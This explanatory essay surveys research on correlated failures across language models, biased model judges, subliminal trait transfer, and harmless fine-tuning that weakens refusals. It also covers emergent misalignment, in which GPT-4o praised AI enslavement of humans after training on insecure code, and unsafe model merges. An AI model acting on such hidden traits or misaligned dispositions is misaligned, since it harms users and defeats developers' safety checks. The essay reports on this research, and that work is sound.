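Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra-X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. For similar reasons, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a set of models is.

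More capable models agree more in their mistakes, at least on the tests researchers have used. Kim and colleagues found this on both leaderboards and in a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The pattern held after they accounted for models sharing a company and, where they knew it, an architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same result with a different measure, called CAPA:

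CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the agreement that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would both be right on 64% of them and make the same mistake on another 1.3%, so expected agreement is about 65.3%. If two models with that accuracy actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

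Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA, which measures how much models' mistakes overlap, rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Their early analysis suggested that using Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer, may not be enough to restore diversity.

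These figures may overstate the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would choose the same ones more often than random choice predicts. Answer keys also contain mistakes. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, the benchmark behind many such comparisons, contain errors. If the key is wrong, every good model will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes than of a weak one's. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000 in a harder version of MMLU, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some of these, all 37 gave the same answer, which could reflect a shared misconception or a wrong key.

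Estimates of how alike models are also depend on the baseline. Suppose every model gets the easy half of a test right and, working independently, gets half of the hard questions wrong. Each model is then wrong on 25% of the whole test. An analyst who ignores differences in difficulty would expect two unrelated models to fail together on 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, of the questions. They actually fail together on 12.5%, so the analyst may conclude that they are suspiciously alike, even though question difficulty fully explains the overlap. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the estimated similarity can almost vanish depending on the choice of baseline and on which models and questions the analyst includes.

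Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the trend. The effect seems to be real, but its size is uncertain. The models that Goel and Kim studied are also well behind today's frontier.

Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but is more limited. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law and found that those that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Correlated errors probably contributed to this gap, but weak models can also outvote a strong one. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but this may not reflect much knowledge. If each question had four options, 15 models guessing at random would do just as well by that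 measure.

### When similar models judge and teach one another

Similarity between models also distorts developers' tests of them. Many developers use one language model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 others, without giving the judges an answer key. The correlation between a model's grades and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of that, since an accurate model deserves high grades and also resembles an accurate judge. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

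In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen had scored 41% and the Llama 51%. According to Kim and colleagues, a judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it inflates the scores of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own family.

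As developers' models become more similar, they also gain less from training on one another's outputs. In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones, over 180 training runs. The larger models improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy.

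### The same ideas in different words

Testing whether models come up with the same ideas requires questions without a single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, such as writing a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers using software that represents the meaning of each one as a list of numbers. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 71% to 82%, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases in advertisements for the same phone case.

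Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a score of 71% does not indicate much similarity on this scale. They sorted the answers to each request by the idea behind them and found that even answers with different ideas typically scored 70% to 72%, because they shared a topic, a format and a chatbot's tone. Some excess similarity remains, since answers to the same request in the original data scored above 80% two to three times as often as answers with different ideas.

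They also counted ideas directly. Fifteen newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared it to a river. Among answers that settled on one comparison, the effective number of ideas was 1.86, meaning the answers were as varied as if they had been split evenly among 1.86 ideas. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so this result exaggerates the general pattern. When asked to avoid clichés, the models gave answers that scored as less similar but did not clearly contain more ideas. The effective number, averaged over the twelve topics, rose from 3.3 to at most 4.0, which could have been chance.

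Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that *Artificial Hivemind* had no human answers for comparison, and people have likened time to a river since antiquity. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared language models with people in 2025 and, as Kim and colleagues report, found that the models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. So the loss of variety is probably real, though smaller than the 71% to 82% suggests. A developer who asks three companies' chatbots for research ideas can expect a good deal of repetition.

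### A trait that passes through lists of numbers

Training a model on another model's outputs can pass on traits that nobody can see in those outputs. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026.

Researchers gave one copy of GPT-4.1, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy, the student, only on those numbers and asked it for its favourite animal. The student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite animal, according to EFE's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*. Students also encouraged crime and violence after training on numbers from a teacher that behaved badly, even though the researchers had removed numbers with dark associations, such as 666.

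The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A fondness for owls shifts a model's internal calculations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. When an identical model trains on those numbers, it learns to imitate them by making the same internal shift, and so becomes fond of owls too. A different model represents things differently inside, so learning the same numbers need not make it fond of owls. When the researchers cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing, almost none of the trait reached the student.

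Later experiments weakened the condition but did not overturn it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) used two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had trained several versions with different starting weights or different data. For each pairing, Tang and colleagues counted how many students came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did. Control students trained on numbers from an unmodified model.

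| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

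The effect therefore doesn't require a shared starting point, but it is far weaker without one. Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model wrote a million number sequences while instructed to love cats. After training on these sequences, a second Qwen model named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama model did so in a few percent.

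Training on another model's answers can transfer skills as well as tastes. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters and then had it answer ordinary instructions. Training another copy of the Qwen model on those answers improved its letter counting by up to 32.5 percentage points. A Nemotron model, from Nvidia, trained on the same answers scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

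Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on the size of the adapter, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually faded if the system prompt differed between training and testing. However, Tang and colleagues produced the effect while training all the weights of a small Pythia model. It is too inconsistent to be a good way to sabotage a rival, but developers can't assume it will fail.

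Different base models therefore give some protection against hidden traits, at least when developers exchange data as simple as lists of numbers, but less when they exchange richer material. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering. They also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which anyone can do with an open-weight teacher. Students from the teacher's own model had no consistent advantage, and the student picked up the preference in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Most of these experiments used small models and harmless preferences for animals, so nobody knows how well the results apply to dangerous behaviour in large models.

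### When everyone relies on the same judgement

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a group can make worse decisions by sharing an algorithm, even if that algorithm is more accurate than each member's own judgement.

In a made-up example, two firms each hire one person from a pool with a single outstanding candidate, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Both can use the same algorithm, which ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time. Either can instead use its own recruiter, who picks that candidate 50% of the time if the candidate is still available.

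If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the outstanding candidate 72% of the time, which gives each firm a 36% chance. A firm that switches to its own recruiter has a 50% chance when it goes first. When it goes second, the candidate is still available 40% of the time, so its chance is 20%. That averages 35%, so neither firm gains by switching alone. But if both switched, one of them would hire the candidate 75% of the time, because the second recruiter could catch what the first had missed. Each firm would then have a 37.5% chance, up from 36%.

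AI developers are in a similar position when choosing which research ideas to pursue. Each is right to use the most accurate benchmark available, but if all of them do, they may all reject an idea that the benchmark underrates. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that a shared algorithm doesn't always do harm. In the example, it does harm only because the algorithm is just a little better than the recruiters. If it ranked the outstanding candidate in its top two 80% of the time, sharing it would be the better choice for everyone.

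In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed that systems built from shared components, such as the same training data or the same base model, will fail the same people more often. Someone whom one firm wrongly rejects can normally apply to another, but if every firm's system makes the same mistake, they will all reject that person. The experiments supported the proposal for shared data, but the results for shared base models were mixed and depended a good deal on how each team had adapted the model.

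Kim and colleagues tested the idea by using their résumé data to simulate a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With 20 firms, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview if the firms chose independently at random, and 75% would get none if they all used the same model. When each firm used a language model picked at random from the set, around 20% got none, about as many as if five or six firms had chosen independently at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and accurate systems should agree about them, so the 20% shouldn't be read as an error rate.

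Several theorists think the worry is exaggerated. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that applicants can gain from monoculture on average, because firms still fill about the same number of jobs and the people who get offers have more to choose from. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the most that one kind of hiring market can lose when firms act on shared advice, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare is not severe. But applicants can do well on average even if the same few people lose every time, which is the harm that concerned Bommasani and colleagues.

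*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) suggests that every firm could use one shared system that combines many different algorithms. In its simulations this did best, followed closely by firms that each used their own algorithm, with an ordinary shared algorithm further behind. Similarly, AI developers could work separately and then combine what they have built. But the shared system's performance depends on the variety of its algorithms, so somebody still has to develop different ones. That variety need not reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that for many tasks, many equally accurate models disagree about individual people.

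### What shared foundations make easier

If two developers fine-tune the same base model and one result is worse, the cause must be the fine-tuning. With different base models, they would also have to account for differences in data, architecture and training. Sharing a base model also lets developers reuse one another's work, since an adapter fits only the base model it was made for, and simple merging works only for models derived from the same one.

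The experiments on Pythia models illustrate both the benefit and the risk of sharing. Tang and colleagues could vary one ingredient at a time only because someone had published a matched set of models. While using the set, they found that some models that were supposed to have different starting weights had the same ones. Anyone who had relied on that difference had inherited the mistake. Tang and colleagues trained two replacements with different starting weights.

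One repair can also work for a whole family of models. Rishabh Bhardwaj and colleagues showed in 2024 that a developer can calculate a set of weight changes that makes a model refuse harmful requests, then add it to models that have lost this behavior during fine-tuning. Harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with adapters and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models whose developers had retrained all the weights. Such a correction makes sense only for models with a common base, because weights in the same position do not have the same function in unrelated models.

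A hundred developers with unrelated models would each have to find and repair their own model's flaws, and many would never look. If the models share a base, one developer's discovery of a flaw in it can help all the others fix it. But every model derived from that base has the flaw until someone finds it, and those whose developers never apply the correction keep it afterwards.

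## What happens to models as many developers modify them

A derived model has its base model's flaws plus whatever its developer changed, on purpose or by accident. The largest study of how models change from one generation to the next is *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg published in August 2025. They collected the public records of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and arranged them into family trees.

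When developers upload a derived model, they can tag it with its parent's name and say whether they fine-tuned, quantised or merged it, or made an adapter. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to link models into family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, has 18 children, five fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the fine-tuned children have children of their own, but one of those lines keeps branching, and the whole tree contains 147 models over five generations. Some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations long. The trees leave out any model whose developer didn't name its parent, although researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry from its weights.

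### Why siblings are more alike than parent and child

Laufer and colleagues measured how alike two models were by comparing their metadata, the labels that give a model's licence, languages, task and so on. They turned each model's metadata into a list of numbers, one for each term. The number is higher if the term appears often in that model's metadata and if few other models have it, so sharing a rare label counts for more than sharing a common one. For two lists v and w,

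similarity = (v · w) ÷ (|v| × |w|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists term by term and adds the results, and the bottom adjusts for their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the two models have the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they share no terms.

The comparison covered only fine-tuned models, because quantised models and adapters rarely have descendants and merged models have more than one parent. Models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random, as one would expect. But siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent, were more like each other than like their parent.

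If developers changed models at random, each modified model would resemble its parent more than its siblings, the other models made from the same parent. For example, if every child changes 10% of its parent's traits at random, each child matches its parent on 90% of traits, but two siblings match on only about 81%, because both usually have to keep a trait for it to match. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if they tend to change in the same direction. If a company releases a model under its own licence with eight languages listed, and ten developers each upload a version labelled "Apache 2.0, English", those ten versions will be more like one another than like the original.

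Some of this resemblance probably arises because developers share fine-tuning tools that fill in some labels automatically. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the website also affect what developers report. They repeated the analysis with two other measures of similarity and with the models' documentation in place of metadata, and found the same general pattern each time.

All of these measures compare descriptions of the models, not their weights or outputs, so the study can't show whether siblings behave alike. For example, a model fine-tuned to write secure code and one fine-tuned to write insecure code could have identical metadata.

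### Looser licences, fewer languages, shorter documentation

The descriptions do show which way developers tend to change licences. Parent and child models had different licences in 15% of 320,065 links. If that rate applied independently at every step, fewer than half of lineages would still have the original licence after five steps. Laufer and colleagues were able to order the 20 most common licences so that 84% of the changes went from a licence earlier in the order to a later one. Company licences and others that restrict use are mostly at the beginning, and permissive or share-alike ones mostly at the end.

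The licence for Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement. When developers change the licence, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Someone who reads only the derived model's page may therefore not know about restrictions that still apply. The study didn't count how many of these changes broke the original terms.

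Base models often list many languages, while their fine-tuned children usually list one or a few, most often English. A child may still handle languages that its developer didn't list, but a developer who fine-tunes and tests a model only in English won't notice if its Hindi gets worse. In 23% of parent-child links, the child had a different task from its parent, so tests of the parent may not cover what people use the child for.

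A model's main documentation is its model card, which is meant to explain what the model does, how its developer tested it and where it fails. About 67% of the models had a card, and most of those without one didn't belong to any family tree. Derived models nearly always had a card, but it was less informative. On average it was about half as long as the parent model's card, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters, and about 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

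A short model card can be enough for a compressed copy, since it may only need to link to the original and state the compression method. But for a fine-tuned model, an automatically generated card typically lists the training settings and leaves the developer to fill in the sections on intended uses and limitations. If the developer never does, users cannot tell whether anyone checked for side effects.

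### What people download

Most of these changes reach very few people. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with nearly 2.7 million public models on Hugging Face in February 2026. After they removed recent uploads and small repositories, 967,002 remained, of which only 66,909 had at least two likes. According to theCUBE Research's summary of an August 2026 Hugging Face report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. In March, Hugging Face (2026) had reported that about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads. The two counts may have used different methods, so the exact share is uncertain, but both show that use is very concentrated. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of downloads between June 2020 and August 2025.

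The derived models that reach many people are often repackaged ones. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that publishes compressed and reformatted models, had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account and 4.6% for Qwen's. People who compress a model usually want it to behave as it did before, so the most widely used changes are probably among the milder ones. However, an error by one popular repackager could affect many users.

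Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, point out that automated software tests download small models repeatedly, which inflates their download counts. But a company can download a model once, run it on its own machines and serve a million customers. A little-known model can also matter because of the models derived from it. Lambert and Brand counted only derived models with more than five downloads and left out reformatted copies. They found that the share of new derived models based on Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

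People also don't choose models mainly by testing them. Wu and colleagues trained a program to tell the most downloaded 10% of the models they studied from the bottom 80%, using features such as the length of the model card, the number of files and the size of the model. Given one model from each group, the program would rank the popular one higher about 86% of the time. None of the 31 features measured how well a model worked, though one recorded whether its developer had reported results. The study doesn't show whether good documentation attracts users or developers with many users write better documentation.

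### Better models that few people find

People who choose models without testing them may miss good ones. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, looked for these overlooked models by giving more than 2,000 models from four families the same 2,500 questions, drawn from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They compared models only within a family, so the better ones cost no more to run.

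| Family | Model picked at random | Best official version | Best model in the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% |

A typical modification made the model worse, at least on general tests, and Kahana and colleagues describe the vast majority of uploads as low-quality or broken. (Some of these models may have been good at a speciality that the tests didn't cover.) But every family contained a little-used model that beat the official versions. Judging by the study's average ranks, the best official version did worse than roughly 5% of the models in the Qwen2.5-7B family and more than 20% of those in the Mistral family.

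The gains for the two Qwen families are small enough to be partly luck. With 2,500 questions, chance can easily move a score by a percentage point, and the highest of several hundred scores probably benefited from luck. Mistral's gain of 14 points is far too large to be explained this way. The best Llama model for mathematics raised accuracy on a set of school-level word problems from 83.2% to 96.0%, but the problems have been public since 2021, and a model trained on them would also score well.

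These tests are good evidence that many small developers find improvements, because researchers who had no part in making the models ran them. They also show a weakness in how improvements spread, since developers can't switch to a better model they haven't heard of, and more than 90% of these models had no documentation of the ability they were best at. Having many developers helps less if everyone else keeps using the official version.

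Finding the good models need not take much testing. Kahana and colleagues devised a search that first tests every model on a few questions, then uses the remaining questions to test the best 100. With an average of 50 questions per model, it usually found one of the top few models in each family. But the search selects only for high scores and does not check for side effects.

Compression is a clearer success because outside researchers have tested its side effects. In 2022 Elias Frantar and colleagues, a small academic team in Austria and Switzerland, published GPTQ, a quantisation method that could compress a model with 175 billion weights to 4 bits per weight in about four hours on one chip. This barely changed how well the model predicted text. Two years later, Junyuan Hong and colleagues tested how GPTQ and other compression methods affected toxicity, privacy, fairness and five other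 aspects of trustworthiness. Models compressed to 4 bits behaved about as well as the originals, but at 3 bits they could become considerably worse. Thousands of people can therefore use 4-bit compression with some confidence.

Medical models have a weaker record. In 2024 Daniel Jeong and colleagues compared medical models with the general models they came from, choosing the best prompt for each model separately. On medical questions, the medical language models did significantly better in only 12.1% of comparisons, about equally well in 49.8% and significantly worse in 38.2%. Their developers had reported improvements, but some earlier comparisons had left out the original model or used a prompt that suited only one of the two. A hospital that chose a medical model for its name and its developer's test scores could easily have ended up with one that was worse than the general model it came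 from.

### What fine-tuning can change by accident

A chatbot learns to refuse dangerous requests during training, and its refusals depend on many of the same weights as its other abilities. Fine-tuning it on medical questions adjusts those weights to improve its medical answers, but nothing in the process protects the refusals unless the developer adds examples of them.

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data are harmless. They fine-tuned chat models on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, and then made 330 harmful requests. The share of clearly harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer who only wanted a more helpful assistant could have weakened either model's refusals this way without noticing.

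These models are old, but later research has found the same problem in newer kinds of model. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that take speech as input. Training on harmless recordings raised the rate of unsafe responses from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers had selected the recordings to do as much damage as possible, so an ordinary dataset would probably do less. But the developer of a specialised model has little reason to check which kind of dataset they have. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also notes that the effect on safety depends on which harmless examples a developer chooses.

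Further training on harmless examples doesn't reliably undo the damage. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that one model, after narrow training, described an unrelated picture as a skydiving scene and received a misalignment score of 95. After the harmless training, its answer to the same picture was judgmental and stereotyped and scored 55. One answer doesn't show how well such repairs work on average, but the researchers describe the recovery as partial. The correction that Bhardwaj and colleagues calculated for a whole family of models worked better, though a developer has to know something is wrong before applying it.

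### Narrow training with broad effects

In these cases, a model mostly becomes more willing to comply with harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on many unrelated tasks, even when nobody asks it to.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in early 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some praised the enslavement of humans by AI, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was only about 5% for an open-weight Qwen coding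 model fine-tuned the same way.

A model trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user requested it for a computer security class. So the insecure code alone was not enough to cause misalignment. It seemed to matter whether the examples showed an assistant deceiving its user.

Others have since produced the effect with different data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, and the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, researchers have found emergent misalignment in several model families and sizes, even with the smallest possible adapters.

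Some attempts to reproduce it have been less successful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one by Schreiber and Goldstein, who repeated the training on 12 open-weight models from different random starting points. Only two became misaligned consistently, and the effect was concentrated in the largest models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it much more fragile than earlier papers suggested. At first, a few good examples seemed to cure the models almost immediately, largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could switch back and forth repeatedly.

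How researchers measure misalignment is part of the problem. They usually have another model score each answer and count those below some threshold as misaligned. If five of a model's answers score 25 and another five score 35, moving the threshold from 30 to 40 doubles its rate of misalignment without any change in its behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that published rates shift substantially with the judge and the threshold. The rates can also include answers that reflect incompetence rather than malice, because damaged models say strange things too.

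The effect is therefore real in some models, but the percentages don't carry over from one model to another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it also varies within a single model, which may answer some questions badly and others normally. They could partly predict which questions it would answer badly by examining the original model's internal activity before any narrow training. If that holds up, whoever tests a popular base model could warn developers where models built from it are most likely to go wrong.

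Accidents of this kind are probably less common than weakened refusals. Betley and colleagues used thousands of examples that were all bad in the same way, whereas code that a careless developer collects from the internet mixes good and bad. But a developer could buy or generate a narrow dataset with a consistent fault. Fixes also need careful testing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites research on three methods that reduced misalignment, but particular prompts, some of them completely innocent, could still trigger it. A developer who tested only with ordinary questions might think the problem was gone.

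### Merging two models into one

Merging is the closest thing in AI to the gene exchange in Crona's model, where two groups each hold half of the best combination. Suppose developers A and B have fine-tuned the same base model, one for medicine and one for coding. Somebody else can combine the results without any training data by calculating, for every weight,

merged = base + a × (A − base) + b × (B − base)

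where a and b set how much of each developer's change to include. If a weight is 0.40 in the base, 0.50 in the medical model and 0.36 in the coding model, and a and b are both ½, the merged weight is 0.40 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.43. This is simply the average of A and B. It can work because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, and the changes made for different skills often don't interfere much.

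In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one image-recognition model with different settings, then averaged the resulting models instead of keeping the best one and discarding the rest. They added a model to the average only if it improved the result on held-out images. The merged model got 81.0% right on a standard test, compared with 80.4% for the best single model, and took no more computation to run.

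Combining different skills can bring larger gains. In 2024, researchers at Sakana AI merged a Japanese language model with two English models that were good at mathematics. All three were derived from Mistral-7B. The researchers used an evolutionary search to set how much of each model to use. The best of the three solved 30% of a set of mathematics problems written in Japanese, and the merged model solved 52%. Sakana ran these tests itself, but this is still a good example of what a divided field can do, since different groups had made the three models for their own purposes.

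Merging can also combine faults. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes experiments in which Hasan Hammoud and colleagues found that one unsafe parent could dominate the safety of a merged model, while its scores on ordinary tasks barely changed. An average of two models need not behave like an average. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever some internal signal is above 5. The safe parent produces a signal of 8 for a dangerous request and the unsafe parent produces 1. If the merged model produces 4.5, it will answer the request, even though half of it came from a model that would have refused. (The numbers are invented, and real models have no single signal that works so simply.)

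*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) gives less cause for concern, at least about one kind of merge. It tested mixes of chat models from the Gemma and Qwen families with their own base models, in proportions from 10% to 90%. As the base model's share rose, safety scores on a test of toxic language fell, then levelled off near the base model's own score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk because it is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download.

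That argument is reasonable for people who want to do harm, because they could use the base model anyway. It is less reassuring for ordinary users, who may expect a merged chatbot to have the chat model's safeguards. It also doesn't cover merges with a third party's fine-tuned model, which may behave worse than the base model.

Merging can also repair damage. *AlignMerge* describes a method called SafeMerge, which compares each layer of a fine-tuned model with a safety-trained model and restores only the layers that have drifted too far. It reduced harmful answers in Llama 2 and Qwen models with almost no loss of usefulness. But somebody still has to test the result. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, warns that a merged model's safety may vary with the capability involved, so one overall safety score isn't enough. Testing the original models doesn't establish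 that the merged one is safe either. Developers could merge a hundred adapters for one base model into 4,950 different pairs, even using only equal shares, and each pair would be a new, untested model.

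## Whether checking can keep up with the number of changes

Nobody is likely to test 4,950 merged models thoroughly. At best, someone will run each one through a benchmark and keep those that score well. This removes most of the useless changes, but if good changes are rare, the useless ones that pass can still outnumber the good ones.

Suppose developers make 1,000 changes and 5% of them, or 50, truly help. A test detects 80% of the helpful changes and wrongly passes 5% of the rest. It passes 40 good changes and about 48 useless ones (5% of 950). A change that passes is therefore slightly more likely to be useless than useful, even though the test is right about 94% of the time. (A test that rejected everything would be right 95% of the time.) In general:

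share of passing changes that help = h × s ÷ (h × s + (1 − h) × f)

where h is the share of all changes that help, s is the share of helpful changes that the test detects, and f is the share of the others that it wrongly passes.

Adding developers can lower h, the share of changes that help. If many newcomers have little experience and only 1% of changes help, then out of 1,000 changes the same test passes 8 good ones and about 50 useless ones, so only 14% of the passing changes are good.

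A second test can fix most of this problem if its errors are independent of the first one's. At the original 5% false-positive rate, a second, equally accurate test leaves 32 good changes and about 2 useless ones. It rejects eight good changes, but 93% of what remains is useful. Correlated errors weaken a group of checkers, just as they weaken a group of developers. A second test with the same flaw as the first removes almost none of the 48 useless changes that passed the first. If half of the 48 passed because of a shared flaw, those 24 pass again, along with about one of the others, leaving 32 good changes and 25 useless ones.

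### Picking the winner from noisy scores

Developers often rank changes by score and keep the best, which introduces another error. Suppose 20 models would each get 70% right in the long run, and each answers 1,000 questions. Luck typically moves a score by about 1.4 percentage points. If each model's luck is independent, the highest of the 20 scores will average 72.7%, and with 100 models it will average 73.6%. On 1,000 new questions, the top-scoring model should get about 70%.

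Picking the top scorer is still useful because models do differ in ability. If their true abilities vary as much as luck does, about half of the winner's lead over the average is real. But reporting the winning score without a fresh test overstates how good the winner is, and the overstatement grows with the number of entrants.

The best-known dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 17 points wins about 52% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested several private versions of a model and published only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

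They also submitted one model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the site, replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, at roughly 20 points either way. That is true, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from this noise.

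The size of the benefit is harder to settle. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena objected that the researchers had simply chosen how much the simulated models varied. Arena estimates that a developer gains about 11 points after testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and that the gain shrinks as new votes arrive. With margins like those in the experiment, the best of 20 identical models would gain about 20 points from luck, so the true gain is probably closer to Arena's figure. Neither side is neutral, since Arena was defending its own leaderboard and many of its critics worked at Cohere, which enters models on it.

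Arena said it would mark a model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once. The new votes can correct a lucky score, but not one earned by tuning the model to please the site's voters. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark meant to predict Arena results, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judge, rather than voters, scores that benchmark.

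Large companies can exploit noisy scores too, but 27 separate developers who each entered one model would inflate the winning score in the same way, without anyone hiding anything. A company knows how many versions it tried and can retest the winner, while someone choosing a model in a divided field often doesn't know how many failed attempts other developers made.

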